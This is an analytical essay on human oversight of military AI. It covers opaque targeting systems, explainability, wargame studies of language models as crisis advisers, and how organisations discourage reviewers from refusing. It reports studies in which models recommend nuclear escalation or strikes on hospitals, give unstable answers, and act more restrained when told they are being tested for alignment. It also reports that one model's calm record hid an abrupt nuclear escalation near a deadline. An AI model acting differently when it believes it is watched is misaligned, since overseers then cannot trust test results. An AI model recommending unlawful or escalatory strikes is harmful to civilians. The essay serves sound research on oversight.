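Some trading programs buy and sell so fast that people can only supervise them. If such a program makes a trade its supervisor dislikes, Karlan thinks it is unclear whether the supervisor has done anything. If the supervisor made no decision, there is nothing to call authentic or inauthentic, so Karlan's argument covers only decisions that an algorithm influences but a person still makes.

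A person can be formally in the loop and still have this little influence. Simpson describes an imaginary ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot without being able to judge any of them. Simpson doubts that the operator is responsible for the individual strikes and calls it exploitative for a navy to use such an arrangement to shift liability onto a sailor.

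Karlan's argument therefore applies best to reviewers who still have real influence over the decision. As the pace rises and review becomes nominal, it becomes less clear that the reviewer decides anything, and the concern shifts from authenticity to the more basic question of whether anyone is checking the target.

### Relying on things one doesn't understand

People, including soldiers, sensibly rely on many things they can't explain. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict how a system will behave but don't usually need to know why. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI, and soldiers can use them responsibly once they have learned when the weapons work and when they fail.

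For more complex systems, Wood compares the user to the handler of a combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a good handler knows when the dog is likely to behave unpredictably. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, Buddy, including an aimless search for food and a faster, more frantic one when Buddy knows food is near. A written guide wouldn't help a stranger much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than the handler and still be worse at predicting what the handler's dog will do. Wood concludes that people and AI systems need to train together for a long time, and that explanations are mainly useful to engineers.

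This is a good answer to the claim that every user must understand every system, but it is less convincing for target review. A handler learns what the dog was after within minutes, many times a week, while an officer may never learn whether the house was a command post. Developers can also replace the model, and the officer's experience with the old version may then be misleading.

Testing can make up for some of this missing experience. But William Boothby, a retired senior legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system produced them. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce disastrous answers. Simpson adds that even extensive training with a system doesn't include the real enemy, who will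 change tactics in response to it.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where mistakes would be worse. He doesn't conclude that armed forces must reject whatever they can't explain. He also thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, as long as they stay within the stated limits on use. This is reasonable for a commander who can't test the systems, but it makes the commander's review depend heavily on the earlier review by the state's testers and lawyers.

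A related objection is that critics expect better explanations from machines than from people. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an argument by Zerilli and others that human explanations sometimes fall short of this standard. An experienced officer who says that a house "looks wrong" may be unable to add much. Boothby replies that investigators can identify, understand and learn from human errors, which may be impossible or take too long with AI. That may be too generous to people, who often invent reasons afterwards. But a hidden fault in a model can affect more decisions than one officer's bad instinct, because every headquarters that uses the model may be exposed to it.

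### Whether accuracy matters more than reasons

If an opaque system makes better decisions than people do, a commander who insists on reasons may cause avoidable deaths. Simpson develops this objection with an example from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson expects military software to give similar advice, which will look wasteful or dangerous but will sometimes be better than anything the staff would have proposed.

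Simpson accepts that a patient may choose a doctor who can give reasons over a more accurate machine, because the patient bears the risk. A commander who makes the same choice puts other people at risk, and they can't refuse. Simpson therefore argues that commanders have a duty to follow a system's recommendation if their armed force knows that doing so will better achieve their objective and limit the danger to their troops and to civilians. Responsibility, and any blame, would then fall mainly on the people and institutions that approved the system.

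In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Karlan agrees that authenticity isn't the overriding value. If an algorithm stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, saving the pedestrian matters more than whether the driver's decision was authentic.

Simpson's duty applies only if the armed force knows the advice is better, and that is hard to know in war. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version of AlphaGo learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself. No army can test its software on millions of real battles. Simpson also says nobody can know in advance whether a particular surprising plan is less risky than the plans a human would choose.

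A good overall record doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. Experienced commanders find 60 of them surprising, and 30 of those are wrong. The system is right 95% of the time overall, but only half the time when it contradicts the commander's judgement. Testers could keep a separate record for surprising recommendations, and a commander would learn more from it than from the overall figure.

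Accuracy is also hard to define for some of the judgements that the law of war requires. Sullivan accepts that AI may be better than people at distinguishing military targets from civilians, at least in straightforward cases. A commander must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage of the attack. That advantage changes with the course of the war, and Germany's official position is that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. Testers have no set of correct answers to compare with the software's output. A commander who can't see how the software weighed the two sides has lost some control over a judgement that the law assigns to them.

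### Explanations that mislead

Making the system explain itself does not always solve the problem. Wood gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier analysed a photograph of a dog. One heatmap showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and a second showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two were almost the same. A person who saw only the first would probably have thought the system had good reasons for its answer.

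In combat, an explanation short enough for the reviewer to read in time may leave out the detail that matters. Wood also fears that explainability could become a "check box", leading armed forces to give explainable systems to people who barely know them. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in use as systems without them. A misleading explanation can be worse than none, because a reviewer who sees no reasons may stay suspicious.

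Karlan distinguishes explainable AI, which often uses a second model to describe what the first one did, from interpretable AI, which uses variables simple enough for a competent person to read directly. Other things being equal, Karlan prefers interpretable AI because a second model adds its own uncertainty, but notes that interpretable models often perform much worse. Karlan also doesn't think explanations are always necessary. According to MINT, Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in "No right to an explanation" (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025) that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

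### Whether armed forces may use opaque systems at all

Wood and Rebera think the default should be not to use an opaque system, except where it clearly improves results. Their main example is a commander whose judgement, which they treat as a limited resource, is being used up by fatigue and overload. If the enemy opens another front and neither colleagues nor simpler software can take on enough of the work, the commander may hand a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system to save judgement for harder decisions.

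The exception is sensible but difficult to apply, because a commander must assess their own exhaustion and the system's limits when clear thinking is hardest. Wood and Rebera say commanders who lack the self-knowledge to do this should not have such systems available. It would also help to decide before the fighting starts which tasks a tired commander may delegate.

In another paper, Wood (2026) defends some weapons that nobody supervises after launch. One example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or tractors. A user who knows this can restrict the weapon to an area without farms or building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. Wood calls the weapon "will-extending" because the user has thought about the target and possible mistakes in advance.

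Wood argues that decision-support systems, by contrast, are often "will-offloading", because the recommendation comes first and people tend to defer to it. Someone who approves every strike in this way may have less control than someone who carefully limits an unsupervised weapon. Wood accepts that design and training can make this problem better or worse.

Wood and Karlan both think a person can make the formal choice without the result reflecting what that person wants. They treat full automation differently because Karlan considers a supervisor who watches the program run, while Wood considers a user who sets its limits beforehand. If Wood is right, the decision to launch the weapon could itself be authentic or inauthentic.

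The anti-tank example works because the user knows about the bulldozers. Wood and Rebera note that when an autonomous weapon identifies objects with opaque software, users may not know which mistakes it can make, and then they can't choose limits that prevent those mistakes. The argument for unsupervised weapons is therefore strong for weapons with simple sensors and known weaknesses, but much weaker for those that rely on large neural networks. Wood also assumes competent users who act in good faith, and excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field.

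Karlan says people should avoid opaque algorithms where they add little, and shouldn't settle a major life decision with a quick internet search. But Karlan doesn't recommend giving up opaque algorithms altogether. In fast financial markets, the only real choice is which algorithm to use, and the doctor with the unconscious patient had no other way to learn what the patient wanted.

Karlan also describes a doctor who uses a diagnostic algorithm to suggest a first hypothesis and then tests it extensively. The doctor doesn't know which facts in the patient's file led to the suggestion, but the tests don't depend on those facts. An officer could similarly treat a target nomination as a reason to send a drone or question an analyst, rather than as evidence that the house is a command post.

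## What wargames show about language models as advisers in a crisis

An officer can send a drone to check a house nominated as a target, but can't check advice on how to respond to a rival navy that way. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes language-model applications already in development that would help senior officials with scenario planning. Real crises are rare and nobody can rerun them, so researchers study the models in wargames, where players make decisions in a simulated conflict.

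### A crisis near Taiwan, played by experts and by models

Lamparth and colleagues set their wargame in 2026. An American carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait, and boats of China's maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to it. The militia have already shot at a US helicopter, without reported damage. The game has no correct answer. Players act as senior officials advising the president, who wants them to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

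In the first move, each team recommends when the ships may fire and how to use a new AI defence system. The system can choose targets and either fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. The researchers randomly varied whether teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests. They also randomly varied whether each team had a crew with basic training or a well-trained crew.

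The second move begins with an accident in which the system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. The president has used the system regardless of what the team recommended. In one version, China then claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. In the other, it protests, announces exercises and calls for calm. Over the two moves, teams could choose any number of 21 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to invasion.

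The 214 experts, who had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government, played in 48 teams. The researchers then ran the game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each simulated team, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote about 1,050 words of discussion among them for each move, and chose the team's actions. Ten simulated teams played each of the eight combinations of accuracy, training and Chinese response, for a total of 80 games per model configuration. The experts received no model advice to review.

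### Where the experts and the models differed

| Players | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of aggressive actions in move two after restraint in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

An action counts as matching if Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often the humans and the model chose it. The study had only 48 human teams, so it may have missed real differences for some of the matching actions.

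GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but in that count, opening fire matters no more than gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 would have been a dangerous adviser because it chose to fire at nearby Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per 100 than either newer model did.

In the first move, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, so they weren't simply more warlike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often recommended letting the AI system choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, an arrangement that depends on human review. In the second move, all three increased defence production more often than the experts did, but their other preferences differed. GPT-3.5 favoured calling up reserves or a draft, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

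The percentages in the last column of the table look more alarming than they are because the researchers count every option in the second move as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives. Even a team that chose to preserve the status quo and collect foreign intelligence counts as aggressive. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

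Small changes to the instructions also changed the choices. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100 when the briefing included the president's priorities, although one priority was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. All three models chose more aggressive actions, and more actions in total, when they wrote out a discussion first instead of stating the team's decision directly.

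But no model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or, in other games, as an "aggressive sociopath". The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". An official who asks such a model to stage an argument between a general and a diplomat may get the same opinion from both.

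Real discussions also have faults. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign-policy experiment by Wayne and others in which human groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and revised that judgement less when given new information.

### Why the weapon's accuracy seemed not to matter

China's response affected the human teams' choices, but the AI system's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If the experts really didn't care whether the system erred in 3% or 25% of cases, that would be a problem for human review, because reviewers need to trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one.

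The evidence for this is weak, however. Members of a team decide together, so the study has 48 human decisions to compare rather than 214. If half the teams read each accuracy figure, each group has 24 teams. Suppose that 12 teams with the accurate system let it fire by itself, and 7 with the inaccurate one did. The difference, 50% against 29%, would be large but not statistically significant. For a choice that about half of all teams make, a study of this size has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the difference is close to 40 percentage points.

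The experts may also have had sensible reasons to disregard the accuracy figure. Each team saw only one accuracy range, with nothing to compare it with, and every team read that the system had passed all its tests. A team that wanted a person to control the firing in any case had no reason to change its mind because the system was somewhat more accurate. The experts were also setting rules in advance, and a reviewer who sees a specific recommendation, with a boat on the screen, may pay much more attention to how often the system is wrong.

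### Which findings hold for newer models

The models in this study and in another 2024 wargame, which Stanford HAI summarises in a policy brief, are now several generations old. The second wargame tested five models, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback, so one might have expected later training to solve the problem.

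Newer models still give unstable advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They changed the countries and added sentences to create 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on every model. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

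The choice of model also matters. Of two Chinese models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of ERNIE's escalation answers and 23% of GLM's. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found a similar spread in targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, controlling six fictional countries for 14 turns. Gemini-2.5 attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of its games, and LLaMA-3.1 did so in 66.7%. An armed force's choice of model therefore affects how often a reviewer will have to stop an unlawful strike.

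The wording of a request can still change a model's answer, but the size of the effect varies widely. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. These additions significantly increased nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite work showing that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than when they reason in English.

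The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* had reported that models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the first covers nuclear options and the second covers escalation in general. Some of the differences between countries may also be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

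The evidence is much less clear on whether language models are generally too aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, however, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers.

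Differences in set-up probably explain much of this gap. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a long contest, while the models in the benchmark answered a single question about what a state should do. National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game about Taiwan in which the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive than the human team's decisions, so a bad recommendation will not necessarily be hawkish.

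### Why a good record can mislead a reviewer

An official who uses a language model every day will mostly ask it routine questions, and will reasonably start to trust it if its answers usually agree with what experienced colleagues would say. But its answers in a crisis may follow a different pattern, and the official has seen few of them.

Jensen and colleagues provide good evidence that agreement between models on one subject doesn't carry over to another. They compared eight models in all 28 possible pairs. On whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, because nearly every answer was no. On how far to escalate in a crisis, 27 of the 28 pairs differed. Someone who had tested the models only on nuclear acquisition would have concluded that they were interchangeable.

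In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and often did less than it had announced. Gemini, its opponent, noted this habit and predicted a conventional attack in the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game then escalated to all-out nuclear war. Across all the games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those without a deadline and in every game with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

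GPT-5.2's long calm record was a poor guide to what it would do when time ran out. It was Gemini's opponent, not a human reviewer's adviser. But if an adviser's recommendations change in the same way near a deadline, the change will come when the reviewer has the least time to notice it.

Weak human review is most dangerous when a recommendation looks ordinary but commits a country to more than its officials intended. A shocking recommendation, such as a nuclear strike, may well prompt even a reviewer who has trusted the model for months to stop and ask what has gone wrong. Most of the differences that Lamparth and colleagues found between human teams and language models are less conspicuous. For example, letting an AI system choose the targets while a sailor controls the firing sounds cautious, so a tired official might approve it without much thought, but the human teams chose it less often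 than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did.

Instability is also hard to see because the models in the nuclear benchmark gave a short rationale with every answer. An official who asks once sees one recommendation and a fluent argument for it, with no sign that the next run might recommend something else. The official could ask five times, but that takes time, and a model that gives the same answer each time may still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

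Tests before deployment may also be misleading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. For half of the 12,800 judgements, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With this sentence, the average score fell from about 21 to 7, and every model's average fell.

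The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, not because they all gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and a real test would rarely be labelled so bluntly. But an armed force that relies on obvious tests could tell its reviewers that a system is more restrained than it will be in use.

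### Whether simulated players tell us about real advisers

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They find the escalation in these games unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model that learned from these texts would probably make threats easily.

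This is a strong objection to using such games to predict what human leaders would do. It matters less when the model is an adviser, because a reviewer then needs to know the model's own tendencies. But simulating a player is a different task from giving advice. Lamparth and colleagues told their models to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible, so when GPT-4 chose something that the experts didn't, it failed to imitate them. That doesn't show that its choice was bad advice, because the game has no correct answer and the experts' choices can't be treated as one.

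Models can also give answers in a game that they wouldn't give as advisers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models with a nuclear crisis between two fictional countries. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike. But all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

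Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations, which is closer to what an adviser does, but the models had to pick from a list. In a smaller test that allowed "none of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. In those answers, they usually proposed combining listed options or attaching conditions to one of them. An armed force would also give its system its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. Lamparth and colleagues reply that extra training on military data would shift a model's preferences but not guarantee its behaviour.

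Human advisers are imperfect too. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that people should judge AI players against human play rather than perfection. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether two generals would agree more often than two runs of the same model. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools in a US Air Force experiment produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors.

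An armed force therefore cannot use any of these games to estimate how often its own system will recommend escalation. The finding about instability is more likely to carry over, because a deployed model also answers a prompt that somebody wrote, usually in a hurry. This instability is visible only if somebody asks the model the same question more than once, whereas two generals who disagree will probably do so in front of the commander.

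### What happens when people decide with a model's help

Very few studies give a language model's advice to a person who has to make a military decision. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, with ten employees of the defence company CAE, none of whom had military experience. The participants protected a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each person played four ten-minute rounds, two of them with an assistant built on OpenAI models that suggested the next step and answered typed questions. Some rounds had 5 threats in sequence, and others had 14 that could overlap.

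The assistant's suggestions were mostly credible, but they didn't help. In the busy rounds, participants investigated 84% of threats without the assistant and 67% with it, but resolved about the same share, roughly 42% without it and 41% with it. They may have investigated fewer threats because the assistant drew their attention away from the simulation. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, and about a quarter less time watching the simulation than they did without it.

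Participants could have asked the assistant to explain or defend its advice, but on average they typed only about one specific question per round. Some answers would have misled them. The assistant told one participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. Participants reported trusting the assistant less in the busy rounds, so pressure did not simply make them more credulous.

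Results from ten novices using an unfamiliar and rather wordy tool can't show how trained officers would perform. Price and colleagues also suspect that the task was too simple for advice to help much. Practice may help. According to a War on the Rocks account of a military planning team that used an AI tool, the officers who kept using it may have got better results. But those officers chose to continue, and they may have been better at such work from the start.

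Christopher Whyte ran two larger crisis simulations with experienced professionals, which the VCU Wilder School summarises. Some participants had no AI, some had it as a decision-support tool, and some faced a system with authority to decide by itself. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it only assisted them, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. That may have been reasonable, since they still made the decision. But if officials become cautious only when a machine has formal authority, they may check its advice less carefully than its orders, even when the content is the same.

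The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that officials who trust an AI system too much could all converge on its view, and that an analyst might hesitate to challenge that view. One expert it consulted compared having such a system in a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

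## Institutional deference: how organisations discourage refusal

An analyst in a national security meeting may hesitate to challenge a machine's output, even if they don't believe it, because senior people in the room have already accepted it and rejecting it would mean contradicting them.

### Acting on a prediction before anyone has done anything

The legal scholar Katrina Geddes argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the End of Autonomy* (2024) that predictive systems let institutions intervene before people act. In her view, this moves time and power from individuals to institutions, and the least powerful people lose their autonomy first. This account of her argument comes from MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military*.

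Suppose police expect a man to commit a burglary next month. If they detain him today, he loses a month in which he could have changed his mind, found work or moved away, and he can never show that he would not have committed the burglary. A richer suspect might hire a good lawyer and be free by the evening, which is one reason to expect poorer people to lose more.

MINT Lab then applies the argument to armed conflict. It concludes that a human in the loop can be a "fig leaf", because a reviewer who is short of time and defers to the institution does little for the people the decision affects. This is MINT Lab's inference, and it offers no study of reviewers to support it. Geddes's own field is intellectual property law and information capitalism, according to the Ohio State faculty profile *Katrina Geddes*, which lists articles on subjects such as copyright, deepfakes and predictive algorithms.

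Geddes's earlier paper, *The Death of the Legal Subject*, examines a similar problem in criminal courts. A judge who adds years to a sentence because software predicts another crime takes away the defendant's chance to prove the software wrong. The defendant can't change the score either, since it depends on data about other people. She compares this to prosecuting someone for sneaking into a concert on the grounds that 99% of the audience had no ticket. A person who did buy a ticket would be punished for what other people did.

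Geddes doesn't propose banning such software and leaves open whether it does more good than harm, but she rejects the defence that a human judge always has the last word. Overburdened officials may treat a prediction as a fixed fact about a person, and research she cites shows that people tend to accept numerical assessments and give them extra weight. In one study, risk scores made judges more likely to jail relatively poor defendants and less likely to jail affluent ones. This happens in a system with defence lawyers, public hearings and appeals, none of which is available to a man whom targeting software flags as a fighter.

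### What the reviewer loses and what the target loses

An officer who can't refuse a recommendation has lost a power that belongs to the job. Giving the officer more freedom won't restore the standing to object that the person under surveillance has lost. Even an officer who is completely free to refuse may never learn, for example, that a man under surveillance keeps switching handsets because he repairs phones for a living.

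*The Prediction Society*, a law review article, explains why predictions are so hard to contest. People can try to disprove a false statement about their past as soon as an institution makes it, but nobody can verify a prediction until the time comes, and if the institution acts first, it may never be possible to verify it. Kerr (2013), in *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption*, treats predictions about what will happen if someone is free to act as a separate category, and asks whether the efficiency of predictive technology is worth the threat to due process. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that theories of justified authority are incomplete because they have concentrated on states' coercive power, while states also exercise pre-emptive power.

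These arguments only partly carry over to war. The law of war has never given enemy soldiers a hearing before an attack, and attacking a tank crew doesn't depend on a prediction that the crew could rebut. Long before AI, intelligence officers also put people on target lists in secret, without hearing from them. The loss of standing matters most when software infers from someone's movements, contacts or phone use that he is a fighter, because the attack rests on a claim he might have been able to answer. It matters for detention too, although a detainee is still alive to dispute the claim.

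A strike on the wrong man can also make the software look more accurate. Geddes writes that people who use a predictive system repeatedly start to act as if its predictions were true. They then treat a "high-risk" offender who never reoffends as an error in the model rather than a good outcome. Courts can at least observe that the offender did not reoffend. If an army kills the phone repairer and records him as a fighter, the strike counts as a success for the system, and the next reviewer has less reason to refuse.

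### How approval becomes the easy choice

Most evidence on how organisations produce deference comes from outside the armed forces, so applying it to target review is partly guesswork. But it suggests several ways a headquarters could discourage refusal without forbidding it.

Before a reviewer sees any recommendations, testers and lawyers have certified the system, a ministry has bought it and a commander, who in Boothby's view may assume that it is lawful, has told the staff to use it. A captain who refuses a recommendation can therefore seem to be disputing the work of all these people, probably without having seen the test results. It would be impractical for an army to let every captain reopen the certification, but certification is a judgement about the system in general, and the captain still has to decide whether to accept a recommendation about a particular house.

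Organisations can also use a tool's technical reputation to protect it from challenge. Geddes recounts that Fair, Isaac & Company, which developed credit scoring in the United States, promoted the "statistical objectivity" of its scorecards to shield them from anti-discrimination rules. Similarly, a commander could cite a system's overall accuracy when someone raises a doubt about one house.

Once a system is in use, superiors count what staff produce with it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) cites organisational research showing that incentives can distort performance when they reward measurable activity at the expense of less visible work. Approved targets are easy to count. A reviewer who spends two hours establishing that a suspected fighter is a schoolteacher has prevented a death, but the shift report shows no output for that time.

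That research is general and doesn't measure the effect in armies, though armies do set numerical goals. The effect of such a goal depends largely on what it counts. The US Army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour includes decisions to dismiss a target, so a reviewer can contribute to it by refusing. Unlike a quota of strikes, this goal doesn't favour approval, though it still puts reviewers under time pressure.

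An organisation can also give the reviewer less influence than the people who want the result. Geddes describes such a conflict in American life insurance at the turn of the twentieth century. Insurers employed medical examiners, who tended to reject applicants, and agents, who tended to accept them. New York Life responded by selling "sub-standard" policies, at higher premiums, to applicants it would normally have rejected. Insurers also adopted points systems, which let a clerk rate the risk from a paper form without consulting a doctor. The clerk took a base value from the applicant's height and weight, then added or subtracted points for other factors.

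The insurer changed its procedure so that its doctors' objections stopped fewer sales, which meant it didn't have to order them to approve more people. The tables then made the doctors' opinions less necessary. This made business sense because higher premiums covered the greater risk. A military headquarters has no similar way to offset the risk of a doubtful target. It could still copy the procedure by creating a category of "lower-confidence" targets that staff may approve under looser rules. Reviewers who used to reject doubtful targets would then be choosing between approval under the normal rules and approval under the looser ones.

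Rank makes the imbalance worse. A lieutenant who doubts a nomination may need a good performance report and the next posting from the colonel who wants the strike. The colonel can apply pressure without making a threat, just by asking in front of the rest of the staff why the nomination is taking so long.

### What happens when people expect to answer for their decisions

A reviewer's decision to object also depends on what they expect to have to explain afterwards. Psychologists tested this in flight simulators in the 1990s, with mixed results.

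In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a study of 25 airline pilots who flew simulated flights in which they could make errors by trusting the automation. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors, a pattern the researchers found only when they went back over the data. Pilots who feel responsible may be more careful people to begin with, in which case an employer can't produce the effect by announcing that everyone is accountable.

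In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that some kinds of accountability reduced automation bias among students doing a simulated flying task. An automated aid monitored the instruments for them and was usually right. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions less often. Making students answer for other things, such as their speed, didn't bring the same benefit.

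It matters whether a headquarters holds reviewers accountable for speed or for accuracy. A reviewer who must explain every delay is accountable, but has a reason to check less. Neither experiment involved a superior who wanted a particular answer, and the students could overrule the aid without offending anyone, so neither can show whether accountability for accuracy would still help a lieutenant with an impatient colonel.

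### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

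One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only the pilots overlooks how years of flying with automation had left them poorly prepared to take over. A targeting officer who approves 400 correct recommendations and then a wrong one is in a similar position. The log shows who approved the recommendation but not who set the pace of work.

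According to MINT Lab, Thomas Hellström predicted in 2012 that people would increasingly hold the weapon itself responsible, because they want somebody to blame for a deadly event and an autonomous machine is a convenient candidate. In *Computer says, “war”*, an introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that political and military leaders may feel relieved of moral responsibility if people wrongly believe that a machine can bear it.

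Both predictions could come true in the same case. A minister might tell parliament that the system malfunctioned while a military inquiry disciplines the captain who clicked "accept". MINT Lab doubts that institutions will fix this themselves, and asks why any of them would voluntarily close a gap in responsibility that serves its interests. That is a little too cynical about armies, which have practical reasons to want errors caught, even if they would rather not discuss them in public. Attacking the wrong target wastes munitions and sometimes kills their own soldiers.

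A crumple zone also may not make reviewers more deferential. Someone who expects to be blamed for a bad strike has a good reason to check it, as the students did when they had to answer for their accuracy. The effect depends on how the organisation treats a wrong approval compared with a wrong refusal. A captain who approves a bad recommendation can point to a certified system and a commander who wanted the strike, but one who refuses a good recommendation and lets a rocket crew escape made that decision alone. If superiors are harder on the captain who refused, approving is safer for a captain's career even when it is worse for the mission.

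### Deference near the top

Senior officials have more authority than a captain but face similar temptations in a crisis. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, argues that decision-support systems can weaken human moral agency while speeding up operations. He points to automation bias, over-reliance and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to a machine).

Anthropomorphism probably matters more with language models than with older software, because language models write like a thoughtful colleague. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may be more willing to defer to a recommendation if they think it came from reasoned and even ethical deliberation. Officials who think the system has already considered civilian deaths may not do so themselves.

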